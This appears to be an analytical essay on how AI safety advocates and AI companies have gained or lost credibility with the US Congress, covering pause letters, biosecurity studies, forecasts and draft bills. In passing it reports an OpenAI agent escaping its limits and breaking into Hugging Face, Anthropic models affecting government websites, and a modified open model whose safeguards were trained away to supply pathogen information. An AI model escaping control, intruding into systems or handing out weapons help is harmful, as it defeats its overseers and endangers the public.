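In a letter dated 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee applied something like the truth test to the whole field of AI safety. The three Republicans and three Democrats, led by the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. President Biden's executive order that October had given NIST a large role in AI policy, and the agency was setting up an AI Safety Institute that could give research grants to outside organisations.

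House lawmakers applauded NIST's work on AI but worried about the research it might pay for. They wrote that findings in the field "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revising work in response to expert criticism. They also saw significant disagreement about the field's scope and definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they wanted to avoid paying for invalid evaluation methods or for research that companies would keep secret, and that they asked NIST to brief their staff on the grant process.

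The letter did not name the grant recipients. Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that one of the planned recipients was the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. Politico's sources were an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. In a footnote to the letter, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

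A spokesperson for Lucas said NIST told committee staff on 2 November that it intended to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. The spokesperson said suspicion grew when NIST then mentioned neither grant at a public listening session on 17 November or at a staff briefing on 11 December. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process, had made no decisions and maintained its scientific independence. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership, and Lofgren's office declined to comment.

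Critics outside Congress went further than the letter. The policy professional, whom Politico did not name, said that people worried about existential risk had no benchmarks and did not meet the standards of measurement science. Critics also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, thought Congress was beginning to notice "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language".

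RAND came under suspicion for several reasons. NIST had handled the grants badly, through no fault of RAND's, but RAND had chosen to publish a report without academic peer review. The complaint about self-referential findings applied to an entire field, including researchers who had never asked NIST for money. The remark about benchmarks came from an anonymous employee of a company with its own interests in AI policy. Inexperience does not explain all of this, since RAND had advised the government for decades and its senior staff had contributed extensively to Biden's order.

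The committee still supported the institute itself. In June 2026 it voted unanimously for a bill to codify the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had signed the 2023 letter, sponsored the bill.

### Who has to prove what

The six lawmakers were asking for evidence that met ordinary scientific standards. A stricter standard would require evidence of harm that has already happened. Its defenders reasonably argue that anyone can describe a catastrophe, and that a committee has less time for real catastrophes if it spends time on imaginary ones. Even *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which takes a precautionary approach, accepts that not every imaginable risk deserves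 resources.

Very large stakes make the problem worse. Suppose a reporting rule costs $50 million a year and would prevent one in ten of the disasters it addresses. If each disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the rule pays for itself when the annual chance of a disaster is above 1 in 2,000. If the advocate says the damage would be a thousand times greater, that threshold falls to 1 in 2 million. No staffer can tell a risk that small from no risk at all, so an advocate could justify almost any law against almost any threat by raising the stakes far enough.

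But waiting for harm has a drawback too. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 2,000 a year, the first would take 2,000 years to arrive on average, and after a permanent loss of control nobody could pass the law. A few years without disaster are also weak reassurance. Even if the chance were 50% a year, we would have a 6% chance of getting through four years unharmed.

Calls for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when such calls helped to protect industries from regulation. These cases show how opponents can misuse a high standard of evidence when a danger is real. They can't show that a particular danger from AI is real, and someone warning of an invented threat could cite them too.

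Another approach is to shift the burden of proof. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes a version of the precautionary principle under which the people promoting a technology must show that it is safe enough. The paper examined policy reports from US states and found that they hardly considered slowing or refusing AI, and that industry had disproportionate influence on the committees. No developer could satisfy a strict reading of the principle, though, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause serious harm.

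Casper and colleagues propose that governments first make the evidence easier to get. They list 15 regulatory goals for identifying and studying AI risks, and find that the United States, the EU, China and four other countries could all do substantially more. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* similarly treats weak evidence as a reason for incident reporting and independent risk assessments. Proposing such measures seems the strongest reply to a staffer who wants evidence of observed harm, because companies hold much of the relevant information and an outside advocate can't produce it. It also does well on the utility test, since the staffer can support a reporting rule without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. However, the evidence might arrive too late to be useful.

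Agency officials face a similar standard under both parties. Trump withdrew an earlier memorandum on evidence in policymaking and ordered agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science, but *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) finds a common logic in the two directives. Advocates have a good reason to publish their methods, because researchers can then reproduce the tests behind a warning even when the catastrophe it describes would happen only once.

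Legislators have sometimes acted before a disaster. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, in September 1957, before the first large American nuclear power station had opened. The Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. It thought such an accident extremely unlikely but couldn't calculate the odds. AI safety advocates offer similar evidence today. But the nuclear industry wanted the law because it capped liability at $560 million, and companies had been unwilling to build without that protection.

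Congress has acted on early signs of pandemics and has sometimes been wrong. In 1976 it funded a national vaccination programme after a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, the pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness. In December 2005 Congress still approved $3.8 billion to prepare for pandemic flu, although bird flu had killed fewer than 100 people worldwide and did not spread easily between humans. Advocates of that spending could point to the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. AI safety advocates have no comparable disaster to cite, so they depend more on tests and smaller incidents.

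## Claims that go beyond the evidence

Advocates whose only evidence is tests and small incidents are tempted to overclaim, which means stating a risk, a date or a research finding with more confidence than the evidence allows at the time. They might treat an open question as settled, name a date that then passes, or stretch a finding beyond what the study showed. Carelessness, such as using false names or poor citations, is a milder fault, but it gives critics something easier to attack than the claim itself, which may be sound.

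Whether somebody overclaimed depends on the evidence they had at the time, not on later events. Someone who announces on weak evidence that a bridge will fall this week has overclaimed even if the bridge does fall.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that this did not mean halting all AI research or withdrawing existing products.

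The Future of Life Institute's open letter urging a halt to AI development had false names on its list of signatories before the press embargo lifted. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates appeared near the top, which made Altman seem to be asking his own company to stop. Pirate Wires' *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that the institute admitted both signatures were fake. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported two more false names, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter. Emailing the most famous signatories would have prevented this. The institute now says that every signature it publishes goes through email verification, spam filters and review by a vetting team.

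The letter's citations were a more serious problem. It cited 12 pieces of research in warning that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" posed profound risks, and four experts objected to the use of their work, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had argued that present-day AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Tegmark replied that citing researchers only meant claiming that they endorsed the sentence that cited them. But a staffer who looked up Dori-Hacohen's paper would have noticed that it supported a different argument.

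The letter still seems to have helped its cause among European politicians more than it hurt it. In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament replied with an open letter. They disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements" but agreed with its core message (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and they promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems the original letter was about (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). One of them, Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the AI Act through Parliament, called the proposed pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but treated it as a useful signal, according to Fox News. No policymaker appears to have complained publicly about the false names.

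Some of what critics dismissed as hype in 2023 has since come true. Models can now find and exploit security flaws, which once took skilled specialists. The OpenAI agent's escape in July 2026 would have seemed far-fetched to many people when the letter came out.

### Chatbots and biological weapons

In 2023 several researchers warned that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. They worried most about open-weight models, because anyone can download one and train away its safeguards. That June, a group at MIT that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt reported on a classroom exercise. Within an hour, students without scientific training had got chatbots to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and explain how someone might obtain them. In October, Esvelt and other colleagues described a similar exercise with Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. The ordinary version mostly refused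 to help, but a modified version gave some participants nearly all the information they would need to obtain the 1918 influenza virus.

Neither study had a comparison group that used only a search engine, so although both showed that chatbots would pass on dangerous information, neither showed that chatbots made it easier to get. A legislator deciding whether to restrict the models would need to know whether chatbots do this.

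Some advocates wanted to stop the release of open models such as Llama 2. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of the year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research: "We can prevent the release of a LLaMA 2!" It also reports that the Center for AI Safety proposed banning open models trained with more than 10^23 calculations, which would have covered Llama 2. Meta released the model in July 2023, and nobody is known to have made a weapon with it.

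RAND, whose earlier biosecurity report the House Science Committee had criticised, ran the missing comparison between planning a biological attack with a chatbot and with the internet alone. Small teams spent seven weeks planning an attack on paper, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. In January 2024 RAND reported no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students the same month and found a slight benefit from GPT-4, too small to distinguish from chance. Both studies used 2023 models and were too small to rule out a modest effect.

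Later results are mixed on whether AI models would help novices make biological weapons. In a 2025 test of practical virology problems, OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists who took it. In May of that year, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. But that summer, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance.

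An advocate could truthfully alarm a Senate aide by citing the virology test or reassure her by citing the laboratory trial. The 2023 warnings correctly predicted that models would soon know much more virology, but any suggestion that Llama 2 made an attack much easier was wrong, or at least premature.

The clearest sign of lost trust is the Science Committee's letter to NIST, though its complaint covered the whole field. Other legislators have made stronger claims than the researchers. In August 2026 Bernie Sanders, citing a study in *Science*, told three AI chief executives that AI had created new viruses for the first time. Common Dreams quotes him adding that such work, in the wrong hands, could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. A study showing that AI created new viruses doesn't establish how likely that outcome is.

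### Forecasts with dates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023). He said that AI could then fill in only some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, and did so unreliably. If progress continued, he saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years it would fill in all of them and allow many more people to carry out large attacks.

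The three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. Nobody has shown that a model can supply every missing step to an amateur, but a "substantial risk" of something can be real even if it doesn't happen. Amodei's wording therefore made the forecast hard to prove right or wrong. In a later letter to Congress, he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI still placed the danger in the future and warned of a "real possibility" that knowledge barriers "will meaningfully erode". The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI* reports that they asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. That request is easier to defend than the forecast because screening would be useful whether the barriers fell in two years or in ten.

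The best-known forecast that gives dates is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who had earlier co-written the paper on counterproductive altruism. The scenario describes, month by month, how an American company automates its own research during 2027 and soon afterwards builds superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. Vice President JD Vance, whom few advocates could have met, said in May 2025 that he had read it.

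AI 2027 gave 2027 as roughly the most likely year for the developments it describes, and said they could well take longer. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that it is wrong. Few people who hear the title in a hearing will know that the date was this uncertain. By late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the paper's lead author, had moved his central estimate to around 2030, which was a reasonable response to new evidence but looked to critics like a retreat.

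After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction that was "effectively proven wrong". None of the 2027 dates had arrived then, and none has as of December 2026. If 2027 ends without an automated research company, policymakers will probably raise it even with advocates who never endorsed the scenario.

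### Extinction as a certainty and as a percentage

Weiss-Blatt collects some of the most confident statements of 2023. Tegmark said that before long there "won't be any humans on the planet". Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, didn't expect humanity to survive the century and doubted it would survive the decade. Both men made these statements publicly and later spoke to legislators, Tegmark at a Senate forum and Leahy in the House of Lords.

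Tegmark's sentence, taken literally, expresses a certainty that the evidence of 2023 couldn't support and most AI researchers didn't share. In a survey of 2,778 of them that autumn, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. AI risk specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave 0.38%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most experts still see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole.

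Giving a percentage is more honest than predicting disaster with certainty, but a staffer can't easily check the number. Suppose she thinks two advisers are equally likely to be right, one who puts the risk of extinction over the next decade at 10% and one who puts it at 1%. If the decade passes safely, her confidence in the first adviser should fall only from 50% to 48%. Had he said 90%, it would fall to 9%. An adviser who gives a moderate estimate therefore loses little credibility when nothing happens, but for the same reason the estimate can't earn him much trust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, since there is no record of similar events to calculate them from and no accepted theory to derive them from.

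In September 2026 the percentages reached Congress. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and personally put the risk above 10% over the next ten years. These claims were more careful than Tegmark's because they said only that AI could kill everyone. About half of the researchers in the 2023 survey had also given at least 10% on one version of the question, though it had no ten-year limit. Coxon was overclaiming only if readers took "the people building AI" to mean all of them.

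*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on a House committee, who spoke anonymously, as saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that visitors who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but still supported a select committee on AI, partly so that its staff could learn about the subject.

Solender also reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post, which had over 100 million views, with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Republican leaders in the House showed no sign of urgency before or after the warning. On this evidence,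 the warning lost Coxon at most one lawmaker's trust and gained him the attention of many others.

### The senators' complaints of October 2026

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October, shortly before Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public. According to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026), Moreno quoted Hubinger's figure and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly". He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product while warning them that it might lead to their extinction. He complained of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary" and wanted to hear more about how AI could defend the country.

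John Curtis, a Utah Republican, complained later that month that AI executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" when they tried to sell the public on the technology's value. He said he could hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) presents both senators as part of a wider irritation. Lawmakers told her that executives switch between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

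The two senators had different complaints. Curtis thought the executives were bad at promoting AI, which is not a criticism of their evidence. Moreno objected to the warnings, but mainly because they caused panic and seemed inconsistent with a share offering. Those objections would apply even if the 25% figure were exactly right. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, makes nearly the opposite complaint in the same article, that executives such as Altman want the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits.

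Other Republicans had already questioned the executives' motives. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes Senator Ted Budd asking whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". A nonprofit with nothing to sell might escape that suspicion, or it might face it too if the senator doesn't distinguish nonprofits from companies. None of these senators said they trusted independent advocates less.

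The argument in Congress continued after their complaints. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that leading Democrats demanded new restrictions in late November, after a report on safety alarms inside the companies. A week later, Amodei published another letter asking for federal rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

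### Did the alarm of 2023 cause a backlash?

Weiss-Blatt argues that the alarm as a whole turned policymakers against AI safety. In her account, the open letters and media appearances of 2023 frightened governments into considering strict rules. Advocates then asked for more, including a 20-year pause, criminal penalties, and limits on computing power that would have covered models already in use. When these ideas became laws and bills, the people they would affect objected, and politicians regretted having listened to the advocates.

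Weiss-Blatt's main examples of the backlash are the EU AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain catastrophes. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, said that it had perhaps set the bar too high. Startups and academics organised against SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That December, a bipartisan House task force found "limited evidence that open models should be restricted". Weiss-Blatt had predicted some of this, which counts for more than explaining it afterwards. *2023*, her review of that year for Techdirt, already had a section on the coming backlash.

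The timing supports her argument less well than it first appears. Critics were already objecting in 2023. Computing published *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* when the pause letter had little more than 1,000 signatures, and governments still spent the rest of that year moving towards regulation. In 2024, companies began to face specific duties and costs, and they would probably have fought SB 1047's liability rules even if its supporters had never mentioned extinction.

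The officials she cites also give other reasons. Mazzini worried about legal certainty for European companies. Newsom complained in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which would be an odd objection if he were tired of warnings about AI risk. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Her strongest example is the House task force, because it found the case for restricting open models unproven. The change of mood in Washington that she expected in 2025 followed a presidential election in which AI was a minor issue.

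Alarm may divide policymakers more than it repels them. The warnings of September 2026 were the loudest so far, so if alarm reliably produced a backlash, they should have produced the largest one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes them as meeting "political intransigence" in Washington, and the administration's campaign against effective altruists began that month. But more members of Congress also asked for legislation than after any earlier warning.

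The Future of Life Institute has made the same kind of inference in its own favour. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) says the letter started the global conversation about AI risk, then lists the tougher draft of the AI Act, the congressional hearings and the emergency White House meetings that followed. But ChatGPT came out four months before the letter, and could explain much of the political interest and some of the later resistance.

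### Advocates who hide their real concern

Advocates who fear extinction have some reason to talk only about fraud and school cheating. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Videos that safety groups pay for often leave out the most dire forecasts.

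An advocate who keeps quiet about extinction can lose the staffer's trust if she finds out. Suppose his silence gains him 10 points of her trust, and discovery would lose him 40. Silence then helps him only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. He can't count on that if his employer has published essays about human extinction, since she can find them in a minute. Critics also look for this kind of omission. Weiss-Blatt describes effective altruist recruitment at universities as a "bait-and-switch" that begins with global poverty and ends with AI doom.

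Officials have reacted sharply when facts were withheld from them. In late September 2026, Amodei attended a meeting with Trump and did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. The official was talking about withheld incidents rather than withheld beliefs, but the remark accuses Anthropic of bad faith more directly than anything Curtis or Moreno said about the warnings.

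Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that people in AI policy should say what they actually believe. In his experience, listeners respond badly to advocates who seem ashamed of their concern and much better to those who treat it as sensible. Kokotajlo similarly told the Inquirer that many in the movement are too reticent to propose measures that would hurt AI companies. ControlAI has tried the open approach on a large scale, and by the end of 2025 over 100 British parliamentarians had supported its campaign, which explicitly names extinction. That total counts only those who chose to sign, so it can't show how many others ControlAI put off.

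Advocates don't have to raise extinction in every meeting. Someone who visits an office about incident reporting can keep to that subject, as long as he answers honestly if the staffer asks what worries him most. He might say that he puts the risk at one in ten, that many experts put it far lower, and that the bill is worth passing either way. Some legislators will bring up extinction themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable that April, where members of both parties began with chatbots and sensitive government data and ended up discussing their fears of destruction.

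## Mistakes about how laws are made

An advocate who describes the risk accurately can still lose a staffer's trust by misunderstanding how Congress works. Staffers know the process better than most of their visitors do.

### From first meeting to law

Suppose the director of a small nonprofit wants a law requiring developers to tell the government whenever a model breaks out of its limits. A House member's legislative assistant tells him the idea is interesting, meaning only that she will read his memo. He then tells his donors that the office supports his bill. If she hears about this, she will say less to him next time.

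The director should also have checked whether the bill already existed. In November 2026 ethanelasky listed seven federal AI proposals, including an AI Incident Reporting Act. If he asks for a new bill without mentioning that one, the assistant will assume, probably correctly, that he hasn't done his reading.

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so every proposal needs a sponsor. Newcomers tend to approach the most famous member who agrees with them. A lesser-known member of the committee that will handle the bill is usually more useful, because most bills die in committee without a hearing. The two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, are Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, who both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Even with a good sponsor, passing a bill is much harder than introducing one. Members introduced more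 than 15,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and fewer than 300 became law.

A bill's wording determines which committees receive it. If companies must send their reports to NIST, the House bill will probably go to the Science Committee. Broader duties on companies would bring in Energy and Commerce, and prison terms would bring in Judiciary. The director might add prison terms to make the bill look serious without realising that this lets another committee chair block it by not acting. If each of three chairs independently had a 50% chance of acting on the bill, the chance that all three would act is one in eight.

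Lawyers in each chamber's Office of Legislative Counsel turn a member's idea into statutory language. The member's assistant may welcome suggested text, but the lawyers will rewrite it, so she needs to know the reason for each clause. Advocates waste her time if they defend every word. If they bring only principles, whoever brings text will decide the details. Vague proposals can also make legislators suspicious. Curi reports that Alex Bores, a computer scientist in the New York State Assembly, called OpenAI's policy proposals vague and thought the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

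Co-sponsors show party leaders that a bill has support. Thirty from one party may help less than a total of ten from both, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which usually requires support from both parties. A newcomer who first signs up all the legislators who are easy to persuade can make the bill look like one party's project, which makes the remaining legislators harder to recruit.

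Small bills often become law as part of a bigger one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. Staff call the bigger bill a vehicle. The armed services committees usually write their versions in spring or summer, and leaders settle the final text towards the end of the year. An advocate who first proposes an amendment in late November has probably missed that year's bill and must wait for the next one.

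Advocates also have to watch the two-year congressional calendar. Bills that haven't passed when a Congress ends expire and have to be reintroduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act will need reintroducing if it hasn't passed by then. The committee chairs will change too, because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. An advocate who knows only the Republican chairs will have to build relationships with their successors.

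The sponsor will make concessions during negotiations. A chair might accept incident reporting but refuse outside testing, and the sponsor's assistant will quickly need to know whether the director thinks the weaker bill is still worth passing. If he hasn't decided, she will decide without him. If he accuses the sponsor of selling out, other members will hesitate to sponsor his proposals. Even if the bill becomes law, he will still have to ask for money, because appropriations committees usually decide separately whether to pay for a new reporting office's staff.

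A competent advocate can do all this and still fail. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) points to Congress's history of getting stuck on privacy, social media and AI. In September 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described members as far from agreement even while bipartisan talks continued in the Senate Commerce Committee.

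### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) set out in 2023 to get an entire AI safety law through Congress. Its founding announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, contrasted CAIP with groups that were developing ideas and building influence for later. It planned to write legislative text and promote it immediately, and to tell policymakers openly that it was worried about extinction. Its founders thought governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. Thomas Larsen, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, was the first chief executive. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, began as legislative director and later ran the organisation.

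In 2024 CAIP published its model bill, the Responsible AI Act. The bill would have created a federal agency and required permits for the most capable models, which it identified partly by the computing power used to train them. To address the obvious objections, CAIP included an office of standards to keep the technical thresholds up to date, a right for citizens to petition the agency to act on new threats, and a requirement that the agency publish any exemptions it granted.

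No member of Congress introduced the bill. CAIP had written most of the details before the bill had a sponsor, so any sponsor would have had to defend dozens of choices that someone else had made. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP mainly wanted text ready for a crisis, and that he had never been very optimistic about passing it right away. That strategy is reasonable, since Congress sometimes uses existing proposals in an emergency, but it requires the group to survive until the emergency comes. CAIP closed in 2025, about a year before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face.

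In his appeal for donations that spring, Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP had been unable to get money from traditional donors and would have to close within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for future advocates to succeed. The warning is plausible, even though it also helped his case for donations. A staffer who has spent hours with a small nonprofit that then closes may give less time to the next one.

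CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* reported that Claudia Wilson finished a careful estimate of the model bill's cost in the group's last normal week. Green-Lowe put the cost at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion a year for the industry. Any office considering the bill in 2024 would have wanted such an estimate.

People who knew CAIP disagreed about what had gone wrong. A government relations specialist who had never worked with the group or promoted its bill thought Green-Lowe had assembled a strong, experienced team. CAIP's defenders admitted it had made some hiring mistakes, but also blamed funders for preferring research and setting an unreasonably high bar for advocacy.

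CAIP closed for lack of money, but political conditions best explain why its bill did not advance. Congress passed no broad AI safety law in those years, even for companies with far larger budgets, and Stanton described AI legislation as largely stalled even in November 2026. Inexperience may have made it harder for CAIP to find a sponsor, although veteran lobbyists would also have struggled to sell a permit system to that Congress. Inexperience may also have hurt fundraising, if donors held back because they thought CAIP was doing the job badly. Asya Bergal's fund had set a higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers for roughly that reason. Unless CAIP's would-be donors explain their decisions, outsiders can't know how much this mattered.

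### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic faced a backlash over a draft AI safety bill even though it had plenty of money and a professional federal affairs team. On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating on Capitol Hill. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

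Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

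The draft also contained a preemption clause, under which the federal law would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state rules, but according to Hashim, Anthropic's version also prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators, so only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules. The preemption clause confused offices that knew Anthropic had broadly opposed preemption.

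A company spokesperson initially defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days Anthropic partly retreated. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, published a longer reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the company's published framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shown the text to a few offices. He said the company still supported preemption only in return for a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the clause so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

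Cimino also pointed out that the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries came directly from California law. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought Anthropic had invented the number, and Curi notes that other states have similar provisions. But California uses the threshold to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose. Anthropic used it to limit when the government could stop a model, which is much more favourable to developers. Mowshowitz objected that the old threshold had been a compromise with industry, and that AI safety advocates were in a stronger position after the incidents of 2026. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to revisit the threshold.

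In a public post in early December, Dario Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report: presenting the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and writing the preemption clause too broadly. He added that he hadn't read the draft himself, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a serious attempt, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress, and probably published the text.

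The offices that received the draft could not have known that Amodei regarded it as a sketch. Anthropic should also have expected a leak, since any one office could pass the draft on. A draft isn't ready to send to Congress if the advocate would be embarrassed to see it in Politico.

Some critics thought Anthropic knew what it was doing. Hashim preferred the draft's provisions on company security and escaped models to those in the FRONTIER Act, but still thought Anthropic was protecting itself from a government that had already targeted it, forcing it in June to withdraw its most advanced models. If Hashim is right, Anthropic's main failing was self-interest rather than inexperience. A staffer reading the draft couldn't easily tell which was responsible, and Curi found that the partial retreat increased distrust in Washington.

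Officials had the same difficulty with Anthropic's late disclosure of the safety incidents affecting government websites. Curi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often release bad news on Friday nights, and that regulators wonder whether this is deliberate or "the work of inexperienced teams struggling to navigate Washington". Anthropic says it briefed officials once its reviews were complete and is helping the administration's new AI task force develop a process for reporting incidents. AI companies complain that the current process is unclear, which partly excuses the delay. But Anthropic could have told officials before the September meeting that it had found a problem and was still investigating.

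### How a definition can exclude the best evaluators

Anthropic's draft would have let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. Some people involved in writing another bill were considering much stricter conditions for independent verification organisations (evaluators with a government licence), according to ethanelasky, who spoke to them at a conference in November 2026. He couldn't name them or share their drafts, so his account is second-hand, and the wording may since have changed.

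| Possible condition | Whom it could exclude |
|---|---|
| The evaluator must be a for-profit company | Nonprofits, including METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities |
| It must not hire anyone who has recently left a leading AI developer | Groups that recruit people with inside knowledge, even if those people own no shares |
| It must not take money from funders linked to a developer | Groups funded by Coefficient Giving, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic |

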